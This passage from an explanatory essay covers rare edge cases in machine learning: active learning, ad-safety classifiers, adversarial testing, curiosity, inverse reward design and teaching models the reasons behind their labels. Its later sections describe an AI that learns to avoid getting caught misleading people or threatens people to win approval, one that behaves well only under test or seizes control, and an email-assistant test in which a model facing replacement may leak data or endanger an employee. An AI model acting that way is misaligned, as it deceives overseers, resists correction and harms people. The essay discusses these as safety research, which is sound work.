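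*Active Learning for Decision Trees with Provable Guarantees* (2026) gives a stricter guarantee. With high probability, its algorithm returns a classifier whose error is at most 1 + ε times that of the best one available. If the best classifier gets 0.01% of inputs wrong and ε is 0.1, the limit is 0.011%, whereas a bound that allows one extra percentage point of error would permit mistakes on every rare case. But if the best classifier makes no errors, the returned classifier must make none either, and in the star, the learner would have to ask about almost every photograph to be sure of that.

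### Online learning and the timing of mistakes

In online learning, the learner labels each input as it arrives and then finds out the correct label. Later inputs need not resemble earlier ones. The halving algorithm keeps every hypothesis that has been right so far and predicts the label that most of them give. When the prediction is wrong, at least half of the remaining hypotheses were wrong too, so the algorithm discards them. With 1,024 hypotheses, one of which is correct, it makes at most ten mistakes, even if an opponent picks the inputs.

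Littlestone (1988), in *Learning Quickly When Irrelevant Attributes Abound*, studied learners of this kind and found one with a limit on mistakes that grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant features. Increasing that number from a thousand to a million roughly doubles the limit.

*Mistake bounded models*, a set of study notes, points out that an online learner using the halving algorithm makes only one mistake on the star, where each hypothesis makes an exception for a different single input. Nearly all the hypotheses give the usual answer on any input, so the learner gives it too. It is wrong only when it reaches the true exception, and that mistake identifies the correct hypothesis. The online learner does not need the roughly 1,024 questions that the active learner used to rule out such an exception, because it can wait for the exception and get it wrong once.

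So the one mistake is on the edge case. The limit on mistakes doesn't restrict when they happen, and this one could come after ten million correct answers, on the input where an error does the most harm. A "knows what it knows" learner would have asked for the label instead of guessing.

The guarantee is weaker if no hypothesis is perfect. Some methods then limit how many more mistakes the learner makes than the best hypothesis to a multiple of the square root of the number of inputs. If the multiple is 1, that allows 1,000 extra mistakes in a million inputs. If edge cases make up a thousandth of those inputs, a learner could misclassify all of them and stay within the limit.

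### Choosing questions in practice

Nobody can list the hypotheses a neural network might learn, so developers use simpler signs that a label would be informative. In uncertainty sampling, they request labels for the inputs on which the network is least confident. They would request a label for a photograph to which the network assigns a 51% probability of being a cow before one to which it assigns 99%.

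Labelling the photographs the network is least confident about has the same weakness as abstaining on low confidence, because a network that relies on the background can be very confident that a camel on grass is a cow. Suppose the network is less than 90% confident about 50,000 of a million photographs, and the developer can pay for 1,000 labels. All 50,000 rank ahead of the camel photograph, so the camel will not be labelled.

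Disagreement sampling trains several networks and selects for labelling the inputs on which their predictions differ. This finds the camel only if at least one network has learned something other than the background. Normally trained networks may learn nearly the same rule, as Lee and colleagues' two networks apparently did on Waterbirds.

Other methods choose a diverse set of inputs to label by grouping the unlabelled inputs according to the network's own features and taking some from each group. But a network that mostly detects backgrounds will group the camel with thousands of cows on grass, so a photograph taken from that group will almost certainly show a cow.

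Random selection has no such bias. If camels on grass make up one in 10,000 photographs, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 10% chance of including one. That chance is low, but it doesn't depend on the network's predictions, which is a good reason to choose some of the photographs to label at random.

Random choice also helps a developer estimate the error rate. Labels that a learner has chosen are not a representative sample of the inputs, so the developer can't use them directly for this estimate. One correction is to choose inputs at random with known probabilities and weight each label by the inverse of its input's probability, so that an input with a 1% chance of selection counts 100 times. This works only if every input has some chance of selection, including those that the network classifies with high confidence.

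Active learning also tends to collect bad labels. The inputs a network is least certain about are often blurred or ambiguous, so people mislabel them more often.

### Google's ad-safety classifiers

*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (Krause and Chang, 2025) describes how Google chose which ads to label when training classifiers to detect unsafe ads. Fewer than 1% of ads in normal traffic are clickbait, so labelling ads at random mostly produces harmless examples. Instead, a language model first labels a large collection of ads, given only a description of the problem. A program then groups similar ads within each label, "clickbait" and "benign", and looks for places where groups with different labels overlap. From each overlap, it sends experts pairs of very similar ads with different labels.

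The pairs lie close to the boundary between the classes, where the model is uncertain, but come from different parts of it so that they are diverse. Some of the experts' labels are used to train the model further and the rest to test it. The process repeats until the model's labels match the experts' as closely as the experts' labels match each other, or until the model stops improving.

The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

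kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Two people who each label 95% of ads benign would agree on 90.5% of ads by chance, so agreement on 95% of ads gives a kappa of only about 0.47.

For comparison, they trained the same models on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. The table gives each model's agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with one another.

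| Task | Model size (parameters) | 100,000 crowd labels | A few hundred expert labels | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

The larger model improved by 55–65% using 250 to 450 training examples. The smaller one barely improved, but it matched the old result with far fewer labels. These experiments reduced the number of labels about 220-fold to 400-fold, which Krause and Chang round to three orders of magnitude. The "10,000x" in the post's title refers to larger models in Google's production systems, but they give no separate results for those models.

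It isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing the ads well, because the experts' labels were also much better than the crowd workers'. The crowd labels had a kappa with the experts of only 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. About 40% of the chosen ads were positive, compared with 5% in the crowd data. A fairer test of active learning would have compared the chosen ads with an equal number of random ones, labelled by the same experts. Krause and Chang say that expert agreement has to exceed 0.8 for the method to beat crowd labels reliably.

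The process is also unlikely to find an unsafe ad that the first model treats as clearly harmless. The ad would sit in the middle of a benign group with no "clickbait" neighbour, so no expert would see it, and it would be missing from the test labels too.

### Poor results and rare classes

Active learning sometimes does no better than choosing examples at random. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021), in *Mind Your Outliers!*, tested eight methods on visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. Across five models and four data sets, the methods did not outperform random selection. The methods tended to select groups of examples that the models could not learn, such as questions about text in a picture or that needed outside knowledge. As the researchers removed more of these examples from the pool, active learning began to help.

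A model may be uncertain because it lacks an example or because the task is too hard for it. More labels help only in the first case, so the model's uncertainty doesn't show whether a label would help.

When a class is very rare, a learner can use up its whole labelling budget before finding a single example. In *Why Label When You Can Search?*, Attenberg and Provost (2010) proposed that people search for examples of the rare class themselves instead of labelling what the learner picks. This worked better when the class was extremely rare.

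A program can do some of the searching if it has a few examples to start from. In *Enhancing User Safety*, Kumar, Xi and colleagues (2026) wanted to catch ads that are offensive only when paired with a particular search. An ad for a "Night Out Dress" is usually harmless, but not when someone is searching for an eight-year-old's graduation dress. They built a network of ads linked by similar images and landing pages, then spread the label "offensive" from known examples to the ads most closely linked to them. These linked ads supplied borderline cases for human labellers.

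They sampled both ads that Google had shown and ads that its existing filters had rejected. If they had sampled only the ads shown, the data would have lacked the kinds of ads the filters already caught, and the new classifier might not have learned to recognise them.

Their earlier classifier illustrates why rare cases need more than a bigger model. Its labels were few and inconsistent, and deeper versions often became more confident in wrong predictions. Asking people to label the inputs it was uncertain about would not have exposed those errors. The new search can also miss such errors, because it starts from offensive ads that somebody has already found. An ad that offends in a new way, with an unfamiliar image and landing page, has no link to those ads.

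### People who hunt for failures

A person can look for mistakes without relying on the classifier's confidence or on a known example. In *Beat the Machine* (2015), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid online workers to find web pages that a classifier would get wrong, such as hateful pages that it would pass as harmless. They paid more when the classifier was confident in its wrong answer, which gave workers a reason to look for the mistakes that uncertainty sampling skips. The workers found errors more often than checks of sampled pages did.

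Dynabench, a website that Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues introduced in a 2021 paper, has people look for a model's mistakes in repeated rounds. A person writes an example, sees the model's answer immediately, and keeps trying until the model makes a mistake. Other people check whether it is a mistake. The confirmed failures become training data for a new model, which people try to fool in the next round.

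Evidence is mixed on whether the gains carry over to other kinds of failure. In a large randomised study, *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues had some workers write questions to fool a model and others write ordinary ones. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial collections, but worse on a varied set of questions from elsewhere. Perhaps people who discover one weakness keep using it, so the training data contain too many examples of it.

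More rounds of collecting adversarial examples may help. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues ran 20 rounds. Models trained on the adversarial examples made 26% fewer errors on a test compiled by experts than models trained on ordinary examples. However, the study used a small set of passages, which people could explore far more thoroughly than all the inputs of a classifier in general use.

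In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues tried to build a filter for machine-written stories that would almost never pass a continuation in which somebody got hurt. Contractors looked for harmful passages that the filter passed, sometimes using a tool that suggested which words to change, and the researchers retrained the filter on those passages.

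Before this training, the contractors took an average of 13 minutes to find a new failure with the tool and 20 minutes without it. Afterwards they took 26 minutes with it and 44 without, and the filter did as well as before on ordinary passages. Finding a failure took about twice as long, but a determined person could still do it in under an hour. These times apply only to the kinds of search used in training, so they don't cover failures that the contractors wouldn't look for, with or without the tool.

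A developer could test whether the gains from retraining extend to other kinds of failure by keeping some kinds out of the search and the training data, then measuring whether errors on those fall too. For example, retraining on camels on grass might also reduce errors on camels in snow if the network has learned to use the animal's features, or it might only reduce errors on camels on grass.

### Language models that ask and answer

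Google's process uses a language model to propose which ads people should see, while other systems use one to provide the labels. *SIEVE* (2024) describes a filter for web text in which a small model learns from labels by GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI. The small model was about as accurate as GPT-4o at about 1% of the cost, and human evaluators preferred its results.

Kumar and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They trained a large "teacher" model on human labels, including several thousand for the cases from their search. The teacher then labelled billions of examples to train a small "student" model that is fast enough to check live ads. In a live experiment, the student cut the number of offensive combinations shown by more than 80% compared with the old classifier, without raising more false alarms. Another language model, not a person, judged which combinations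 were offensive.

When the judge disagreed with human experts on difficult cases, a panel of policy specialists agreed with the judge more often than with the experts, which is some evidence that it is reliable. The researchers also gave it a different structure from the teacher's to make shared errors less likely. But the judge and the teacher are both versions of Google's Gemini. If both classified some kind of offensive ad as harmless, the student would learn to show it, and the experiment would count that as a success.

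Labels from a language model help most when the obstacle is the cost of human labelling. A model that can recognise a camel on grass could check a million photographs for one, which no developer would pay people to do. If the model can't recognise a class or apply a local rule, it will produce a million wrong labels at the same low cost. Some developers now call model-generated labels "silver" data and human labels "golden", and have expert teams prepare a "super-golden" set to check whether the model labels as well as people do.

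### An agent that asked strangers

Most active learning methods assume that somebody will answer every question. In *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022) tested active learning without paid labellers. Their program posted questions under people's public photographs on Instagram, introducing itself as a computer science research project. It used the replies to train a model that answers questions about pictures.

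The program chose its questions to maximise a combination of two rewards:

reward = α × interaction reward + (1 − α) × knowledge reward

The knowledge reward was higher for questions the model was uncertain about. The interaction reward estimated how likely people were to give an informative answer, and was learned from which earlier questions had received one. With α = 0, the program is an ordinary active learner.

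Over eight months, the program asked 236,000 questions, and the share that received informative answers rose from 22% to 33%. When people edited the questions to make them more appealing, the share was 37%, so the program came fairly close to what a person could achieve. Krishna and colleagues also ran versions with only one of the rewards, and a baseline that had to learn to word its questions from scratch.

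| Version | What happened to its questions | Effect on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Both rewards | Informative answers rose to 33% | Accuracy rose to 39.4% |
| Knowledge reward only | Answers fell to 12.3% | Accuracy levelled off at 31.4% |
| Interaction reward only | Most answers of all, to a few easy questions | No improvement |
| Baseline | Questions became incoherent, answers fell to 6% | Data were not useful |

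One sentence in the article swaps the figures of 12.3% and 6%, but two other passages support the version in the table.

The ordinary active learner asked more questions, nearly 275,000, but received only about 30,000 answers, compared with 70,000 for the version with both rewards. People stopped replying as it drifted towards long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were for left-handed or right-handed people. Each answer it did get was about as useful as one given to the other version, so its problem was the shortage of answers.

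The answers contained information that existing data sets lacked. With the full program's data, the model's accuracy rose from 18.1% to 39.4%, while the same number of labels from existing collections raised it only from 11.2% to 17.5%. Open-ended answers can also supply a class missing from the learner's list, which a choice between known classes can't do. For example, when the program asked whether something was a real bird, the owner of the photograph replied that it was a crocodile.

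But the program learned to ask questions that people like to answer. It asked more about materials and colours, and less about what people were doing, how many things there were, and why. The model may need the most help with those neglected questions. The accuracy figures are averages over about 50,000 test questions, so they don't separately measure improvement on rare things.

### What the questions cost

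The Instagram users answered for free, but paid workers had to approve every question before the program posted it. Looking for failures takes more work. At 26 minutes each, a thousand new failures of Ziegler and colleagues' filter would take more than 430 hours to find, not counting the time to check the labels.

People also become less reliable when the cases they are looking for are rare. Kumar and colleagues found that labellers struggled to stay focused and consistent through a stream of mostly harmless ads. They tested their labellers regularly on clear examples, kept labels only from those who scored well, and settled conflicts by majority vote. This removes careless labels, but people who do well on clear examples may still differ on which borderline ads are offensive, and most of the ads that active learning selects for labelling are borderline. Even Google's experts agreed with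 each other only to a kappa of about 0.8, which limits how closely a model can match all of them.

A labeller cannot answer some questions. A photograph may be too blurred to show whether the animal is a camel, or a learner that generates its own images may produce one halfway between a cow and a camel. In other cases the image is clear, but the labeller needs to know what the label is for before deciding, for example, whether the fibreglass cow outside a steakhouse counts as a cow.

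## Whether a learner with goals of its own needs fewer labels

Someone who knows that a farmer wants to count livestock can leave out the fibreglass cow without asking, but a classifier has only its labels. Some researchers hope that a learner with goals of its own, or with some grasp of its designer's goals, would cope better with cases that the labels leave out. "Motivation-based learning" is a loose name for this hope, and no standard method has that name. It could mean a curious learner that looks for things it can't yet predict, a learner that tries to work out what its designer wants, or an AI with so many small influences on its motives that no single error can lead it badly astray. These ideas have little in common, and the evidence for each is different.

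### Reward for surprise and reward for progress

In reinforcement learning, a program chooses actions, receives a number called a reward for the results, and learns to act in ways that earn more of it. The reward usually comes from the task. A curious program also earns reward for meeting things it predicted badly:

curiosity reward = (prediction − observation)²

Suppose a robot with a camera roams a farm and keeps predicting what it will see a moment later. The first camel it meets on grass is hard to predict, so the robot follows the camel and collects pictures of it, even if nobody had noticed that such pictures were missing.

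This reward fails when there is unpredictable noise. If the robot finds a screen that shows random coin tosses as 0s and 1s, its best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 on every toss. Its error on the camel might also start at 0.25, but falls towards 0 as the robot learns how camels move. The robot therefore earns more reward by watching the screen. Burda, Edwards and colleagues tested this in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018) by putting a television in a virtual maze and letting a curious agent change the channel. The agent then learned to solve the maze much more slowly.

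A second formula rewards improvement instead of error:

progress reward = average error in an earlier period − average error in the latest period

The coin tosses now score 0.25 − 0.25 = 0. If the error on the camel has fallen from 0.25 to 0.10, the camel scores 0.15. Once the robot can predict the camel fully, the score falls to 0 and the robot moves on. But the robot can measure its progress only on things it sees repeatedly. If it needs ten observations in each of the two periods it compares, a case that occurs once in 10,000 observations takes about 200,000 observations to measure. The robot could take more pictures by walking round the one camel it has found, but they would be near-duplicates.

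Neither formula involves labels, so experiments are needed to show whether curiosity helps a classifier. Chaplot, Jiang and colleagues tested a variant in *Semantic Curiosity for Active Visual Learning* (2020). Their agent explored simulated homes and earned reward when an object detector gave the same object different labels from different angles, such as "chair" from the front and "couch" from the side. Detectors trained on labelled images from these explorations did better than those trained on images from random exploration or ordinary prediction-error curiosity. This supports the idea that an agent can choose useful things to label, at least among common household objects. However, the agent would earn no reward for a rare object that the detector confidently gives the same wrong label from every angle, and uncertainty sampling would miss that object too.

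Surprise also seems to direct learning in infants. In *Observing the Unexpected Enhances Infants' Learning and Exploration* (2015), Stahl and Feigenson showed 11-month-olds either ordinary events or apparently impossible ones, such as a ball passing through a wall. After the impossible event, the infants more readily learned that the ball made a certain sound. But the experimenters chose the surprising event and supplied the fact, so the study doesn't show that curious infants find rare cases by themselves or need fewer labels.

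A learner can also find an input unsurprising even when the labels don't determine the input's class. A robot that predicts both camels and grass well may also predict a camel on grass well. Its experience could still help indirectly. Watching animals walk might teach it that an animal moves as one object against a still background, which would make the animal rule easier to learn. But the old labels would fit the background rule just as well as before.

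### Treating a stated goal as evidence

In an assistance game, a person and a machine work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is. Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues set out the idea in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). The machine treats the person's behaviour as evidence about the reward, and has a reason to ask when the evidence is unclear. Suppose a machine assigns a 90% probability to its user counting livestock and 10% to her wanting pictures for a menu. If it labels the fibreglass cow "not cow", it has a 10% chance of being wrong. If asking a question is a twentieth as bad as making an error, the machine should ask. This is Chow's rule applied to doubt about the purpose of the label.

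*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) considers a designer who leaves something out of the reward she writes. Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and avoid grass where possible. She has dirt paths and lawns in mind and doesn't think to mention lava. A robot that takes her reward literally may drive through the lava. A robot using inverse reward design instead treats the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, and interprets it in light of the places she designed it for.

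The method assumes that a designer is likely to write a given reward to the extent that it produces behaviour she would like in the training environment:

P(written reward, given the true reward) ∝ e^(β × V)

V is how well the resulting behaviour scores on the true reward in the training environment, and β is how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward.

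Suppose the robot can reach the target in the training environment by crossing a lawn in four steps, two of them on grass, or by going round it in six. Each step loses 1 point. Alice could have written a reward that sends the robot across, but she wrote one that sends it round. If she dislikes grass, so that each step on it should lose 2 extra points, going round scores −6 and crossing scores −8. With β = 1, the probability that she would write the reward she did is then e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁸), or 88%. If she doesn't mind grass, crossing scores −4 and the probability is 12%. A robot that started with the two cases equally likely would now assign a probability of 88% to her disliking grass.

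The robot learns nothing about lava from her choice, because neither route touches any and V is the same whatever lava is worth. If the robot started with equal probabilities that a square of lava is worth −10, 0 or +10 points, those probabilities don't change, even if the written reward gives lava a value of exactly 0.

The robot then arrives somewhere new, where a five-step route crosses one square of lava and a nine-step route avoids it.

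| True value of the lava square | Short route | Long route |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −15 | −9 |
| 0 | −5 | −9 |
| +10 | +5 | −9 |
| Average | −5 | −9 |

A robot that maximises the average reward takes the short route, so its uncertainty doesn't change its choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it choose the route with the best worst case, which is the long one. It would avoid the unfamiliar square even if that square were valuable, and they acknowledge that it would also avoid a giant pot of gold.

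They compare this with how people understand speech. Someone who hears "some of the apples are red" usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Alice's silence about lava would mean something similar if she had been designing for a volcano, but she was designing for a garden and had no reason to mention lava.

### What happened in Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on simulated maps and counted how often the robot entered lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava.

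In the easier tests, the robot had a feature that indicated lava, but training gave it no reason to value that feature either way. It avoided the lava much more reliably than a robot that followed the written reward literally. The method also helped when two sensors agreed in training but one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. The written reward might rely on either sensor, and the training maps could not show which one mattered, just as the training data in the cow and camel problem could not show whether the animal or the background mattered. The cautious robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

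In the harder tests, the robot had no lava feature. It observed 50 numbers for each square, and their distribution depended on the terrain. When the designer's reward was a weighted sum of the 50 numbers, fitted to 1,000 examples of familiar terrain, the robot still avoided lava about as well as before. When the reward instead depended on a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, every method did much worse.

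The classifier has no class for lava, just as it has none for the llama. If a map has 20 squares of lava and the classifier has an independent 5% chance of mistaking each one for the target, there is a 64% chance that it mislabels at least one. The robot may then head for that square. The written reward for "target" is correct, and doubt about the reward arises after classification, so it can't easily correct the label. In a system that relies on a classifier, uncertainty has to extend to the input.

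Making the robot cautious also took some tuning. Planning for the worst value of each square separately worked better than finding one worst case for the whole route, because the robot had only a sample of possible rewards, and any one of them was unlikely to be the worst for every kind of terrain at once. The robot also needed a reference point for judging how bad a route was. Using its starting position encourages it to stay still when it is very uncertain. Using typical behaviour in training worked best here, perhaps because the test maps were so similar to the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the general aim as avoiding actions whose reward varies a lot between the possible goals.

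More environments can provide more evidence. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each environment, and the robot treats each as independent evidence about one true reward. A second piece of evidence as strong as Alice's choice about grass would raise the robot's confidence from 88% to about 98%. But a hundred environments without lava would not change its belief about lava. Someone would still have to think of lava, or the robot would have to ask. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect follow-up questions to the designer to be essential.

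### The set of possible goals

Whether the robot needs fewer labels depends on which goals it considers. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the method assumes only that the robot has prior probabilities for the possible true rewards and can update them. This assumption requires little mathematically, but it allows every goal the robot considers to be wrong.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues raise this objection themselves, with the example of a robot that describes terrain by its red, green and blue values. Suppose the target is yellow, grass is green and lava is red. Yellow on a screen is red plus green, so if the reward is a weighted sum of the colours, the target's value must equal the value of lava plus the value of grass. If the target is worth 10 and grass is worth −2, lava must be worth 12. No goal in the set both fits these values and penalises lava, so a robot that had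 inferred the values of the target and grass would confidently prefer lava to the target.

A "knows what it knows" learner has the same weakness if its hypotheses don't include the correct rule. A wider set of goals would restore the doubt, but if the set is wide enough, the worst case is terrible wherever the robot goes, so it has no reason to move. The method also assumes that the designer's mistakes are haphazard, which isn't true of a designer who always forgets the same kind of hazard.

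### Loosemore's many weak constraints

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Richard Loosemore (2014) takes Hibbard's side in the dispute about smiling faces. The title refers to a story in which a computer told to maximise human pleasure puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Loosemore thinks that a machine able to do this would be too clever to make such a mistake. In his view, such stories assume a machine that reasons from explicit statements, maximises a single score and never doubts its own conclusions.

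In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, Loosemore proposes a system of many weak constraints as an alternative. Such a system works roughly like a person reading a smudged word in a farming report. The visible letters allow "cow" or "cot", the rest of the sentence suggests an animal, and the reader settles on the word that fits most of the clues, none of which is decisive. Loosemore would have the system handle its goals in the same way, so that one faulty statement could not make the whole system fail. He concedes that nobody has built a complete system of this kind, but he counts the world's people, about seven billion of them, as natural examples.

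Loosemore also discusses a safeguard in which the machine checks with its programmers before it acts. Yudkowsky had objected that the machine might rewire the programmers' brains so that they approve. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check its plans would carry out the rewiring without checking that plan first.

A critic then raised a harder case. Suppose the machine takes special care with any plan that forces people to do something rather than giving them a choice. It would need to recognise psychological manipulation as force, even when it consists only of text. Its concept of force might match ours on many examples but differ on this one. Loosemore answered that nobody would have to list the case, because manipulation involves intentional deception, deception has links to harm, and harm conflicts with a great many of the constraints that make up friendliness. He expected systems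 built this way to converge on the same concepts as people, with no unpleasant surprises later.

The critic agreed that many weak constraints should be more robust than a few rigid ones, but would not rely on this. Statistical learning theory provides bounds on some kinds of overfitting but no guarantees about novel edge cases. The critic called the theory too pessimistic, but did not know of a more optimistic one to trust.

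Much of the disagreement is about whether the constraints fail independently. Suppose a system uses the majority result of eleven constraints to judge whether a plan is forceful, and each constraint misjudges about 10% of unfamiliar plans. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 0.03% of the time. If a gap in their shared training examples makes all eleven fail together, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, and adding a thousand more constraints trained on the same examples would not help. Loosemore said such systems have extremely independent constraints. He also accepted that nobody can prove the systems safe, since they work better than any available mathematics predicts.

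Existing networks give some reason to doubt this independence. They combine millions of small influences, yet D'Amour and colleagues' fifty ResNet-50 networks all did far worse on pixelated pictures. Loosemore could fairly reply that an image classifier is only a component and lacks the surrounding knowledge a whole mind would use to notice that something was wrong.

### What would settle it

In his response *Maverick Nannies and Danger Theses* (2015), Kaj Sotala agrees with Loosemore that an AI that misread "make people happy" so badly would have failed much earlier, for example by writing a sonnet when told to stack blocks. But Sotala thinks a system could pass all such tests and still extend its values differently from people. He describes an acquaintance without emotional empathy who long believed that crying was a social strategy, and who was successful and even charismatic despite this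 mistaken explanation of other people's behaviour.

An AI whose needs differ from ours could also develop different values. One of Sotala's examples is an AI that starts with ordinary human views on animal welfare but never eats, so nothing would stop it from valuing cows as much as people. It would have understood the human examples correctly, then reasoned from them without being influenced by a human appetite.

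Some evidence supports the idea that concepts converge. *My new paper*, a forum post about concept learning, cites evidence that the brain forms its concepts by a fairly limited set of rules, which an AI might be able to copy. It also lists complications, including the human body's role in thought.

Researchers could test the disputed prediction by training several systems of different designs to distinguish force from free choice, after removing every example of psychological manipulation from the data. They would then test the systems on manipulative messages. If Loosemore is right, the systems should recognise most of these as forceful, and their remaining errors should be unrelated and become rarer as the systems acquire more constraints. If the critic's worry is justified, some systems will disagree, or all will make the same mistakes. People would have to label the test messages, because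 the systems could agree and still be wrong. Repeating the experiment with many withheld concepts would show whether success on one predicts success on another.

The difficult part would be removing examples of manipulation from the training data. Internet text is full of them, in novels as well as in advice columns, so a language model trained on it already has the supposedly novel case in its training data.

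### Fitting desires too closely or too loosely

A learned goal can go wrong even if it starts out well. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Steven Byrnes considers a future AI that learns in a broadly brain-like way. One learning process improves its picture of the world, and another adjusts its desires to match a reward. For example, learning that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes only a person's picture of the world, while trying a new activity and enjoying it also gives them a new desire.

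The longer the second process runs, the more closely the desires match the reward, including its errors. If the reward depends on people's approval, the AI may eventually learn to extract approval by threatening their families. Byrnes calls this over-sculpting. Stopping early, before the desires fit the errors, works for ordinary overfitting if the intended rule is simpler than the unintended ones, but he doubts that it usually is simpler. "Don't get caught misleading people" is probably no more complicated than "don't mislead people", and the AI might well learn it first, because people react when they catch the AI misleading them.

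Stopping early also leaves the AI with whatever desires it has at the time. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points out that several different motives can produce behaviour that scores highly in reinforcement learning. An AI might want the reward itself, have a collection of situation-dependent habits, or pursue some almost arbitrary long-term aim. Training therefore underspecifies goals as well as classes, so giving a classifier a learned goal may only move the problem.

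Byrnes regards unfamiliar situations as the greater danger of under-sculpting. Suppose an AI has learned to want "human flourishing" and meets a situation that fits some parts of the idea and conflicts with others. A person would consult their own reactions, and the phrase seems clear to people partly because it is close to a synonym for "good". An AI without those reactions has only the associations it learned. A commenter replies that language models already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar moral questions. Byrnes answers that the internet contains plenty of science fiction and opinions about it, so these questions are less unfamiliar than they look.

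An agent with goals may also avoid data that would correct it. Byrnes has never smoked, because he doesn't want to start wanting to. An AI could avoid certain experiences for the same reason, which would be welcome if its desires were good and harmful otherwise. He mentions curiosity as a drive that makes an AI's goals more likely to diverge from those its designers intended, and does not see it as a safeguard.

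He does think people have a partial solution. His hypothesis about compassion in the brain is that we learn what other people's feelings mean while they are physically present, and that this learning pauses when they are absent. The pause would keep us from gradually unlearning our concern for absent friends, even though nothing punishes us for letting them down. He offers no general rule for when to pause the learning in a machine, which a designer would need.

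### Cases too dangerous to test

Developers can test a classifier on a camel on grass by photographing one and checking the output. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, Joe Carlsmith discusses situations in which an AI could seize control and its designers are relying on it to refuse. The designers can't test the AI by giving it a real chance to seize control, because a failure might be irreversible. They have to train and test it on safe inputs and hope that the good behaviour extends to dangerous ones, a problem Carlsmith calls "generalization without room for mistakes".

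If an AI passed a million independent tests on safe inputs, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that its failure rate on such inputs is below about three in a million. The tests would put no limit on its failure rate on dangerous inputs, unless the designers had some reason to think the two kinds of input were alike. The AI might also be able to tell safe inputs from dangerous ones and behave well only during tests. As AIs become more capable, fewer inputs are safe to test, because an AI that is very good at manipulation can do harm in an ordinary conversation.

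Carlsmith doesn't think this makes the problem hopeless. He is confident that his friend Bob wouldn't kill him, although Bob has never had a good opportunity to do so. Designers can also study an AI on far more safe inputs than any psychologist could try on a person. The AI needs to behave safely only on the dangerous inputs it meets, not on every one imaginable. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that the motives that matter most are the ones that lead an AI to reject such opportunities, so its other values could be somewhat strange without causing a disaster.

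### What a goal adds to the labels

A curious learner could collect more pictures of the fibreglass cow from more angles, and perhaps discover that the cow never moves. A learner uncertain about the user's purpose could ask before labelling the cow. If the learner knew that the purpose was to count livestock, it could prefer the rule that requires a living animal, and apply the same rule to a bronze bull or a cow on a billboard without another label. Knowing the purpose saves the most labels, but the learner has to get it from the person who wants the count, because it is not in the pictures or the learner's own desires.

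## What changes when a model is taught the reasons behind the labels

The farmer could write down that she wants to count her livestock and give this explanation to the learner along with the labelled photographs. Where the labels leave the animal rule and the background rule tied, the explanation favours the animal rule, because grass is not livestock. Bayes' rule expresses this in odds:

odds after the labels = odds before × (probability of the labels under the animal rule / probability of the labels under the background rule)

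When both rules fit every label, the fraction is 1 and the odds stay the same. If the explanation has already moved the odds from even to 99 to 1 in favour of the animal rule, they are still 99 to 1 after a thousand ordinary photographs.

Most of the evidence comes from language models, because they can read an explanation and a simple image classifier can't. Much of it concerns how these models act rather than how they classify.

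### Two explanations for the same cheese

OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution are long published documents about how each company's language models should behave. After pre-training on general text, developers usually fine-tune a model on demonstrations of the intended behaviour. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) adds a stage between the two, in which the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss its spec and the reasons for it. These include memos, research reports and blog posts, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*.

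The first test used two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model from Meta. One copy trained on documents that attributed certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, to valuing affordable things. The other trained on documents that attributed the same preferences to liking American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations about cheese.

The first model then preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion. The second agreed more often with pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Cream cheese is both cheap and American, so the cheese data fit either value, and the explanation determined which one the model extended to new subjects. Models that had the documents but no cheese training showed the values less strongly. The Decoder adds that the documents had to present the preference as a consequence of the value, and that mentioning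 both in the same training data wasn't enough.

### An email assistant that learns of its replacement

The main experiment used a fictional scenario in which a model works as a company's email assistant. While reading messages, the model discovers that the company may replace it, and it has a chance to prevent this by doing harm, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The score is the share of runs in which the model takes a harmful action. The fine-tuning demonstrations were single chat exchanges, so a long task with emails and tools was an edge case.

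For this experiment, Li and colleagues wrote a spec that explains why fear of being shut down can distort judgement, and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the ends justify the means. It also draws on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They tested two Qwen models.

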